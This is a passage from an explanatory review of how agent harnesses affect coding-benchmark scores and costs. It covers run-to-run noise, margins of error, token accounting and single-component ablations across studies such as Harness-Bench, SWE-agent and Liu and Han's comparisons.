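The spread depends heavily on one harness, GenericAgent, which scores lowest with all three models. With Qwen 3.6-flash, scores range from 38.5% in GenericAgent to 62.8% in Hermes Agent. Without GenericAgent and a version of it that an automated search had tuned on the benchmark's own tasks, the spread shrinks to 10.3 points on Qwen 3.6-flash, 4.4 on GLM 5.1 and 5.6 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GenericAgent is also by far the cheapest of the original harnesses. A full run with GLM 5.1 costs $86, against $338 to $525 for the five harnesses unrelated to it, so its low scores may partly result from using fewer tokens.

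ClawBeat's *Fryday #8* (2026) gives older figures for both benchmarks, taken from earlier versions of the two papers. For Harness-Bench, it gives a 23.8-point spread on 106 tasks and six harnesses. For Claw-SWE-Bench, it gives a 27.4-point spread and an adapter effect from 19.1% to 73.4%.

### Tokens and failure types

Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. The pass rates are close, but the numbers of tokens used per solved task differ considerably. These counts include tokens from failed runs.

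| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |

With 50 tasks, the 8-point gap on MiniMax is four tasks, and its confidence interval just reaches zero. For four of the six pairs, the paper's failure breakdown lists one or two fewer solved tasks than these pass rates imply, a noticeable discrepancy when the gaps are so small.

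The 40-fold gap in tokens is probably much too large. Goose's total for Qwen works out to about 13,500 tokens per task over 18 turns, or roughly 750 per turn, which is hardly plausible when every call resends the whole conversation. OpenCode's total works out to about 26,000 per turn. In Harness-Bench, where the token totals include cached input, Goose averages 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000, a ratio of 1.3. Harness-Bench uses different tasks and models, but that is unlikely to explain the difference between a ratio of 1.3 and one of 40. Goose's own counter may leave out most of the resent text. Vats and Golev say that accounting differences may contribute to the gap, but they consider the ratio robust because it compares totals.

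The first version of Arjmandi's paper overstated the cost of deepagents because of an error in counting cached tokens, which are input that providers have recently processed and charge less for. Some interfaces include cached tokens in the input count and others report them separately, and Arjmandi's software added them a second time for deepagents only. If 900 tokens of a 1,000-token input came from the cache and 50 were newly written to it, the software recorded 1,950 tokens. The first version reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as the native harness on Opus 4.8 and 1.8 times as much on GPT-5.5. Arjmandi's corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 on Opus 4.8 and 1.2 on GPT-5.5. The Opus ratio is still uncertain because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record.

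Harnesses differ in cost, usually by less than a factor of five. Yao and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot costs 2.97 times as much as OpenClaw and earns full credit less often. Liu and Han found cost differences ranging from under 10% to a factor of three to four, depending on the model.

Vats and Golev also sorted the failed runs into six types and concluded that each harness has its own pattern of failure, whichever model it runs. The clearest case is OpenHands-SDK, whose agents submitted plausible but wrong solutions in 6 runs with Qwen and 8 with MiniMax. The other two harnesses had no failures of this type with either model.

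The other reported patterns are weaker. Goose most often fails by getting stuck and stopping (20 cases with Qwen and 15 with MiniMax), but so does OpenCode (15 and 16). The researchers associate OpenCode with running out of time. However, it was the only one of the three harnesses without a cap on turns, so a run that Goose would have cut off at 40 turns could continue until the 15-minute limit. Some of the difference in failure types therefore comes from the experiment's settings.

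### Whether stronger models depend less on their harness

A strong model may be able to work around an awkward harness, as other models did in Goose when they read files through the shell. Harness-Bench offers some support for this idea. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores vary less across the seven harnesses. The rank correlation between average score and variation is −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B.

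The measure of strength is partly circular, though, because failing badly in one harness lowers a model's average. Qwen3.8-27B has the lowest average of the ten models, but it overtakes Gemma-4-31B if Goose and Nanobot are left out. The trend also fades among the stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest average but varies more than the three models ranked just below it. Full-credit rates show no clear trend either, varying across harnesses by 9.1 points for Sol and 5.1 for the much weaker Gemma.

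Claw-SWE-Bench has a similar pattern. The weakest model, Qwen 3.6-flash, has by far the largest spread across harnesses, but GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both have a spread of 10.2 points, even though DeepSeek scores almost 9 points higher on average. In both benchmarks, the evidence that spread is linked to model strength comes mainly from weak models that do very badly in particular harnesses.

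Strong models can also look less dependent on the harness than they are when their scores are close to 100%. Suppose a worse harness cuts the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a third for every model. A model at 50% drops to 40%, but a model at 95% drops only to about 93%.

In several of these comparisons, the best agents solved nearly every task, which left little room for a better harness to raise the success rate. GPT-5.5 solved all 19 of Arjmandi's contest problems in both harnesses. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared seven models in three harnesses and found that the harness affected cost far more than success, but the best pairing succeeded in 97.8% of its attempts on one of the two benchmarks. The data company Snowflake tested its own harness against others on 65 changes to its codebase, with three attempts at each. In Snowflake's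 *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, Claude Opus 5 has about the same pass rate in all four harnesses, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 does better in Snowflake's harness than in Claude Code. But the best agent with Opus 5 solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once.

Models score further below the maximum on a test from the software company Ramp. In late 2026, Ramp ran models both in their native harnesses and in a generic one that offered only the Bash shell. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) lists the three largest and three smallest losses from switching to the generic harness, along with each model's score on a general intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

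| Model | Index | Native | Bash only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Among 13 models, micjm found that those with a higher index lost less. The index explains about 30% of the variation in how much they lost, and a trend at least this strong would appear about 5% of the time if there were no real relationship.

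A ceiling at 100% doesn't explain these results. If Fable 5.2's odds of solving a task had fallen by the same proportion as GPT-6 Luna's, its score would have dropped to about 65%. The ceiling could be lower than 100%, since some tasks may be impossible or have faulty tests. If only 75% of the tasks were solvable, the same proportional fall in odds would lower Fable's score by less than a point, close to what Ramp measured. But Terra started only 3 points below Fable and lost almost 10, so even a 75% ceiling would not explain all the results.

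Across these six models, the size of the loss is more closely related to the developer than to the model's strength. OpenAI's Terra and Luna lost exactly the same amount, although Terra's index is twice Luna's. Muse Wonder has almost the same index as Terra and lost less than a point. Neither Claude model lost more than half a point. OpenAI's models may rely more on the tools of their native harness, perhaps because of how OpenAI trained them. Because the two Claude models also have the highest index scores, a trend line drawn through models from different developers can make a difference between companies look like an effect of strength.

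## Harness differences compared with the noise of repeated runs

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model in the same harness can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A study that runs each model–harness pair only once can't separate the effect of the harness from this random variation. To measure the variation, the experimenters need to rerun the same pair on the same tasks with nothing changed.

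### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, at two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

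The standard deviation of a single run's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large. At the median, two runs with the same setup will therefore differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty, and so will single runs of two equally good harnesses.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, did not help. At a temperature of zero the model should always pick the most probable token, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can still change which token that is. In one task, the agent had to change Django's paginator, a class that splits long lists into pages, so that programmers could loop over the pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, then phrased the next step slightly differently. One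 run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Chance affects some tasks far more than others. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solves an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run in R2E-Gym. Over five attempts it solves 15.5% every time and 52.9% at least once, so the result varies between attempts on more than a third of the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for five runs of one setup with the model GLM-5.1. Of 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one always failed and 16 had mixed results.

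### From flips to a margin of error

The flip rate is the share of tasks whose result differs between two runs. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task, the results of two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is zero if the agent always or never solves the task, and one half if it solves the task half the time.

The flip rate also gives the margin of error for a comparison of two harnesses. Score each task +1 if only harness A solves it, −1 if only harness B does, and 0 if they agree. The average of these scores is the difference in pass rate. When the harnesses are about equally good, the variance of one task's score is roughly the flip rate f, so with n tasks:

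standard error of the difference ≈ √(f / n)

By convention, a study can detect a difference if it would find that difference 80% of the time with a test that gives false alarms 5% of the time. The difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the 80%). Liu and Han used a set of 45 hard tasks and a larger set with about 445 usable results. They found a typical flip rate of 13% on the hard set.

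| Tasks | Flip rate | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 13% | 5.4 points | 15 points |
| 445 | 13% | 1.7 points | 4.8 points |
| 445 | 7% | 1.3 points | 3.5 points |

Using 13% for the larger set is an assumption. When Liu and Han reran the models, one model's results flipped on 13% of those tasks, but another's flipped on only 6% to 8%, so the table also has a row for 7%.

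The approximation fails for 45 tasks. A difference in pass rate can't exceed the flip rate, so with 13% of results flipping, a 15-point difference is impossible. Liu and Han used an exact test instead. About six of the 45 tasks flip, and if the same harness passes all six, the probability of a split that lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%. With five flips it is 6%, too high to count as significant. They calculate that at this flip rate, 45 tasks are too few to detect any difference with 80% power, while the larger set is enough to detect a difference of about 5.2 points. But a very large harness effect would cause more flips, so a small task set can still reveal a harness that fails badly.

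Running each harness k times shrinks the error from chance variation between runs by a factor of √k. For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median noise level, detecting a 5-point difference takes two runs per agent, a 2-point difference nine, and a 1-point difference 36. These figures are for differences on the same 500 tasks, and testing whether a harness is also better on other kinds of work requires more tasks.

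### Harness swaps compared with reruns

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified and reran many of the model-harness pairs. They removed eight tasks whose tests need a network connection and divided the rest into 45 hard tasks, which should take a person more than an hour, and 447 others. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the others. Every harness had a cap of 300 steps. The agents had no web access, because agents that have it tend to look up the published fix.

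On the hard tasks, a rerun and a change of harness each flip a median of 13% of the results, while a change of model flips 26%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, reruns flip 6.3% to 7.6% of the results and harness changes flip 6.9% to 7.8%.

Equal flip rates do not show that the harnesses are equally good. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p in one harness and q in the other. The flip rate from swapping harnesses is then higher than the rerun flip rate, averaged over the two harnesses, by (p − q)². A harness that raised the chance of success by 5 percentage points on every task would add only 0.25 points to the flip rate, too little for a study of this size to detect. If the same average gain came from turning certain failure into certain success on 5% of tasks, the flip rate would rise by 5 points. Liu and Han's result is therefore evidence against large harness effects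 on particular tasks, but not against a small advantage spread over all of them.

Pass rates are a better test of a general advantage. This table gives the differences in points on the 45 hard tasks, using all the runs of each pair:

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode minus Claude Code | OpenCode minus mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −7.8 | +1.1 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +5.6 | −8.9 | −3.3 |
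| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +3.3 | −5.6 | −2.2 |
| HY4-Preview | −3.3 | −2.2 | −5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +6.7 | +7.8 | +14.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −1.5 | +3.7 | +2.2 |
| Average | +0.4 | −1.5 | −1.1 |

Claude Code, Anthropic's elaborate harness, and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is Bash, solve nearly the same number of tasks on average. The 95% interval for the difference is −2.1 to +2.9 points. On the larger set, Claude Code trails mini-SWE-agent by 1.8 and 1.4 points on the two Qwen models and leads by 1.6 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 2.0 on Opus 5.5, an average lead of about 0.1 points. The Opus comparison covers only the 391 tasks that all three harnesses completed.

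The conclusion can also depend on the choice of models. The first version of the study, which Dickson (2026) reported on in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, compared the harnesses on the first five models in the table. OpenCode trails mini-SWE-agent on all five. It leads on the two models that Liu and Han added later, and with those included, its average deficit is too small to distinguish from zero.

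The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the added models, show how a single run can mislead a team into reporting a harness effect. In the first run on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a significant difference even after correction for the three comparisons between harnesses. Over both runs, the gap is 1.8 points and not significant.

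Liu and Han also checked whether the same harness would win the same tasks again. In their comparisons of harnesses on the two Qwen models, two harnesses had different outcomes on the same task in both runs in 12 cases. The same harness won both times in five of these cases, and the winner changed in seven. Twelve cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. When they compared the two Qwen models in the same way, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases, which could also be chance.

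Comparing the files that runs edited is a more sensitive test. Liu and Han scored the overlap between the sets of source files that two runs changed, with 1 meaning identical sets. The average overlap was 0.80 when they reran the same setup, 0.79 when they changed the harness and 0.74 when they changed the model. Only the model change differed detectably from a rerun.

They also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two other benchmarks. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. HarnessTax, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, also found differences of only a few points, according to Dickson. It ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi (a minimal harness with four basic tools), with three attempts at each of 60 tasks.

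### Two large exceptions

With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trails Claude Code by 7.9 points and mini-SWE-agent by 9.2, more than four times the standard error of 1.7. The likely cause, judging from the logs, is a cap of 32,000 tokens on the length of a single response. The model sometimes reaches this cap while still reasoning. Claude Code then prompts it to continue, but OpenCode has no such step, so the run ends. This ended 34 OpenCode runs, 33 of which failed, most without any change to the code.

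Liu and Han tested this explanation in two ways. They first added Claude Code's continuation prompt to OpenCode, then ran the modified and unmodified versions on 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after an overlong response or without changing any code. The modified version succeeded in 63.4% of attempts and the unmodified one in 58.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. As the unmodified result shows, an agent often solves a task that it failed in an earlier run, so a team that tests a repair only on failed tasks, without rerunning the old version, will think the repair works even if it does nothing.

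With the cap raised to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks, OpenCode solved 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86 with the old cap. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.076).

The deficit is probably real. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 5.9 and 7.0 points in a separate run without its search program installed in advance. The cap may account for only part of the deficit. When Liu and Han leave out every task on which either harness hit a limit or lost its run to a technical fault, the gaps shrink to 3.4 and 4.6 points. That calculation favours OpenCode, since it mostly removes tasks that OpenCode failed.

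The other exception favours OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. The lead is 14.4 points, with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 25.6. It may be overstated, because it is the largest of the 21 differences in the table, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. On the larger set, with the same model, OpenCode leads by only 1.8 points. Liu and Han give no mechanism for the 14.4-point lead.

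They also tested whether the gaps between harnesses vary across models by more than chance would produce. The p-value is 0.013 for OpenCode against Claude Code and 0.019 for OpenCode against mini-SWE-agent. After a simple correction for their three tests, these become 0.039 and 0.057. This is moderate evidence that the effect of the harness depends on the model, and most of it comes from comparisons with OpenCode.

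### Where the extra tokens go

Cost differences are much easier to detect than differences in pass rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code costs 3.2 times as much per attempt as OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Over both runs, Claude Code succeeds in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36. Each solved task costs 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode.

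The input cost of a run depends on the number of steps and on how much text the harness sends at each one. In the first run with GLM-5.3-Flash, the averages were:

| Harness | Steps per attempt | Input tokens per step | Input tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 88 | 75,000 | 6.6 million |
| mini-SWE-agent | 80 | 46,000 | 3.7 million |
| OpenCode | 55 | 35,000 | 1.9 million |

At each step, the system prompt and tool definitions take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Over 88 steps, this text alone adds about 1.5 million tokens in Claude Code. Liu and Han infer that Claude Code also resends the model's earlier reasoning, while a typical tool result is about the same size in all three harnesses.

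A harness with a short system prompt isn't necessarily cheaper to run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent takes 141 steps on average, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and uses the most tokens of the three harnesses. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness costs only 8% more than the cheapest.

### Variance shares in SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, leaving 642. They ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks, counting one attempt per task. The figures in brackets are the number of tasks solved from a hard subset of 51.

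| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

Dan and colleagues split the variation in these pass-or-fail results by source. The task accounts for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% is unexplained. It includes both chance and any tendency of a harness to do better on particular tasks, because each combination of task, model and harness was attempted only once.

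Shares of the variation can make useful effects look tiny, because most of the variation is between individual attempts that pass or fail, and a shift in the average explains little of that. Averaged over the three models, the harnesses score 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%. This 3-point range corresponds to a share of only 0.29%, and the 8.5-point range between models corresponds to 2.65%.

Scores this close to 100% also leave little room to measure differences between harnesses. Kimi K3 failed only 16 of the 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, so even a perfect harness could add just 2.5 points. Inkling, which has more room to improve, scores 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the hard subset, the same two harnesses differ by 11 tasks, or 22 points. Because that subset consists of tasks that several models had failed, it exaggerates the harness's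 effect on typical work. The effect on difficult work is probably larger than the full set suggests.

The rules for repeat attempts may have narrowed the gaps too. If an attempt ran out of time or crashed without a passing grade, Dan and colleagues ran it again with fewer jobs in parallel and counted the new result. They applied this rule to all nine combinations, but a harness that often runs out of time gains the most from it.

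Token use varied more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, although its pass rates in the two harnesses differed by only 1.6 points. But GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million per solved task in every harness.

### A test for interaction on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested directly for an interaction. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data, then ran five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. One harness used ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out in a fresh conversation.

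The analysis compares two regressions that predict whether an attempt succeeds. In the first, changing the harness multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every model. In the second, that factor can differ between models, which adds (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8 parameters and improves the fit by 82.95. If the factor were really the same for every model, the improvement would follow a chi-squared distribution with 8 degrees of freedom and exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time.

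The regression adjusts for the difficulty of each question but not for some questions being unusually hard for a particular model, so it treats repeated attempts as more independent than they are. In the worst case, three attempts carry no more information than one, and the statistic should be about a third as large. It would then be about 28, still well beyond what chance would normally produce.

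The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 is 28 points more accurate with the planner, actor and rater than with ReAct when Starace excludes attempts that hit a fault in Anthropic's web tool. Counting those attempts as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The fault mostly affected the two harnesses with a separate planning step, so counting them understates those harnesses' accuracy. Excluding them may overstate it, if the fault occurred more often on questions that need a lot of web research.

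The ReAct harness also had different tools, with a web browser where the other two had web search and a text editor, so a gap between ReAct and either of the others could come from the tools. The two harnesses with a planning step had the same tools, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on the harder questions still differed by 10.8 points between them. It scored 86.0% when it planned everything first and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater.

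Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder questions the most capable Claude model gained the most from the added structure. GPT-5.5, also a leading model, varied by only 6 points across the three harnesses. All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so these results may not hold for the settings people normally use.

### Why some studies find gaps above 20 points

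Chance does not explain the largest gaps in single-run studies. Even if half of all results flipped between runs, the standard error on Harness-Bench's 274 tasks would be about 4 points. Yao and colleagues found a gap of 39 points between OpenCode and Goose on Qwen3.8-27B, about nine times that error. Claw-SWE-Bench still has a gap of 24.3 points with three runs per pair.

The choice of harnesses explains much of the disagreement with Liu and Han, who did not test Goose. Both studies include Claude Code and OpenCode, which score within 3.5 points of each other in Harness-Bench on every model except Kimi K3, one of the ten tested, which scores 9.5 points higher in OpenCode. On Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode leads Claude Code by 3.4 points in Harness-Bench but trails it by about 8 in Liu and Han's study. So even a result for one model–harness pair may not carry over to other tasks and settings.

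Repeated runs can confirm a large gap between harnesses as well as dismiss a small one. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 averages 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym over ten runs each, a difference of 28.6 points with a standard error of about 0.6 points. Qwen3-32B scores 7.5 points higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent. The repeated runs show that these gaps are not due to chance, but they don't show what causes them. R2E-Gym's limit of 100 tool calls per task, compared with 500 in nano-agent, may have cut off many of Devstral-2's attempts.

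Averaging over models can hide gaps like these. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group. Nearly every model–harness pair made nine attempts at each task, three at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Averaged over models, the harness scores range from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw, which several of the researchers help maintain. But Claude Code is the best harness for five of the models and the worst for five others. Muse Wonder Full scores 38.1% in Claude Code and 56.0% in Pi, and with 900 attempts per pair, chance variation between runs can't explain a gap that large.

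Such a gap can arise even when the model does the main job equally well in both harnesses. In the restaurant task, agents picked the right place in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, mostly because they did not name the files that supported their choice. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed for this reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw.

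## Experiments that change one part of a coding harness

Two complete harnesses differ in many ways, so an experimenter who wants to know which difference causes a gap in their scores has to change one thing at a time, as Liu and Han did when they raised OpenCode's cap on response length. This kind of experiment, called an ablation, switches one component on or off and keeps the rest of the harness fixed. Any difference in score beyond chance then comes from that component, and the experimenter can see in the logs which steps it changed.

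The effect of changing one component still depends on the rest of the harness. For example, a component that helps a model recover from bad edits adds little if the harness already prevents them. Many supposedly single components also consist of several changes.

### SWE-agent and the interface built for a model

The best-known early ablations are in *SWE-agent*, by Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024). They argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and need their own interface, which they called an agent-computer interface. Every line of output takes up part of a model's context window and may distract it, whereas a person can ignore clutter on a screen. SWE-agent therefore shows files 100 lines at a time and lists at most 50 search results. Its edit command replaces a range of lines, displays the result and rejects any edit that introduces a syntax error.

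When both agents were shown a worked example, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and an agent with only a Linux shell solved 11.0%, a gap of 7.0 points. When neither was shown the example, the gap was 9.0 points. The SWE-agent paper also reports a 10.7-point advantage, but that figure compares SWE-agent with the example to the shell agent without it.

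Yang and colleagues then changed the interface one part at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All old tool results kept, not just the last five | 15.0% |
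| No worked example | 16.3% |

The 3-point loss from removing the syntax check could be chance. Although six runs of the unchanged agent all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, the paper's figures for repeated attempts imply that two such runs disagreed on about 12% of the 300 tasks. That gives a standard error of √(0.12 / 300), or 2 points, for the difference between two runs' scores. The losses from removing the edit command, showing search results one at a time and displaying whole files are all more than 2.5 times that error.

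GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer tasks with a search tool that showed one match at a time than with no search commands at all. Yang and colleagues modelled the tool on the search in ordinary code editors, where a person skips to a promising match. GPT-4 Turbo tended to step through every match, sometimes until it had used up its budget or context window.

Every change in the table lowered the score, partly because the team had tuned the original design by hand and with a small automated search. The team tested the plain shell only with GPT-4 Turbo, so the results don't show whether the original design would also help other models.

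Later models have needed much less help from specialised tools. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *Archived Benchmark* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, the SWE-agent team's Bash-only harness. Contamination may have inflated this score, and a score so close to 100% leaves little room for better tools to improve it. To show which models still benefit, experiments must run several models on the same tasks with and without the tools.

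### Context, planning and tools in one harness

Fan and colleagues kept the loop of their own harness fixed and varied its context management, planning and tools. They ran three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (128 billion), all open-weight models, on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. They compared five context-management strategies in windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, but tested planning and tools only in the largest window. In total, they ran 176 combinations of model, benchmark and settings, attempting each task once per combination.

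This table shows how many points each component added on SWE-bench Verified. The context columns compare no context management with the full strategy, which first replaces old tool outputs with stubs and then summarises. The last column compares Bash alone with Bash plus a set of file, search and web tools.

| Model | Context management, 32,000 tokens | Context management, 128,000 tokens | Planning | Separate tools |
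|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | +11.8 | +0.4 | +11.6 | +15.0 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | +30.8 | +3.8 | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | +49.2 | +6.0 | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +51.2 | +1.2 | −0.4 | +23.2 |

Without context management, an average of 79% of each model's SWE-bench runs ended by overflowing a 32,000-token window, and 9% by overflowing a 128,000-token one. None of the managed runs overflowed. In the small window, management helped most for the two models that solve the most tasks in a large window, because they lost the most solutions when their runs were cut off. With the small window, the 550B model solved 6.4% of the tasks without management and 55.6% with it.

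Which strategy a harness used mattered less than whether it used one at all. With the largest context window, stubs alone and summaries alone gave scores within 2 points of each other for every model. At 32,000 tokens the difference was sometimes larger. The 550B model, for example, solved 58.4% of tasks with summaries and 51.4% with stubs. Combining the two was the cheapest approach in seven of the eight pairings of model and benchmark. Fan and colleagues also gave the models a tool for retrieving the text that a stub had replaced. The tool did not raise accuracy, and in more than half of the settings that offered it, no model called it.

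With planning turned on, the harness asks the model to write a plan and shows it the current version at every turn. This kept the smallest model from stopping too early. Its median SWE-bench run rose from five turns to 40, and the share of runs that ended without an edit fell from 69% to 28%. The 550B model and Mistral already worked long enough without a plan. Planning mainly stopped them from repeatedly checking finished edits, which cut their costs on SWE-bench by about 30%. Both models lost a little accuracy, but this could be due to chance.

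The effect of the separate tools is less consistently related to model size. In the Bash-only version, the 30B model kept calling tools that did not exist, much as Qwen3.8-27B did in Goose. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its Bash-only runs ended after such calls. The 550B model did better with Bash alone, at about half the cost on SWE-bench. It wrote larger pieces of code in each command and returned less often to files it had already edited.

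Mistral, one of the two strongest models on SWE-bench, scored 23 points lower there without the separate tools. A third of its Bash-only runs ended without an edit, compared with about 1% when it had the tools. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 6.7 points higher with Bash alone, a difference of only six of the 89 tasks. When it had both Bash and the separate tools, Mistral used Bash for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench and 40% on SWE-bench. How well a model uses a shell therefore depends on the task as well as on the model's general ability.

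Some of the 23 points in the tools comparison may come from differences in checks or in the wording of the instructions, rather than from the list of tools. The separate file tools block edits to files that the model has not read, and they report errors after each edit. The Bash-only version lacks these checks and has different instructions.

### Shortening old results in a small window

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tests another way to stop the history from filling the context window. Like mini-SWE-agent, the control version of Lewis's harness, Yuj, sends the model the whole conversation and ends the run when it no longer fits. With GPT-5.5, the two harnesses agreed on 87.6% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, about as often as identical reruns do in other studies.

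The modified version changes three things:

- Once the prompt reaches half the window, the harness shortens old tool results. It leaves the newest four whole and keeps only the beginning and end of the others, with less text the older they are. In one run, 26,684 characters of output shrank to 512. This takes no extra call to the model.
- A fixed set of rules looks for stalled work, such as repeating a failed command or reading for many turns without editing. When one applies, the harness tells the model to try something else.
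- Other rules correct or block a few predictable command mistakes and keep long set-up output out of the conversation.

Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with three window sizes. The last two columns count the tasks that only one version solved.

| Window (tokens) | Solved by control | Solved by modified version | Control only | Modified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
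| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 9 | 20 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 10 | 9 |

In the smallest window, the control often ran out of room while the model was still reading code. The modified version could continue and found more solutions, but it took twice as many turns in total (6,517 against 3,280). In the largest window, fewer than 1% of the runs reached the limit, so shortening could keep almost none from running out of room. Shortening there starts only at about 131,000 tokens, and it can hide a detail that the model needs later. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.9 to +4.7 points, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

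The control produced 59 more solutions with the largest window than with the smallest, about twice the gain from the modifications in the smallest window. This comparison is approximate because Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times, but using a larger window may help more than filling a small one more cleverly.

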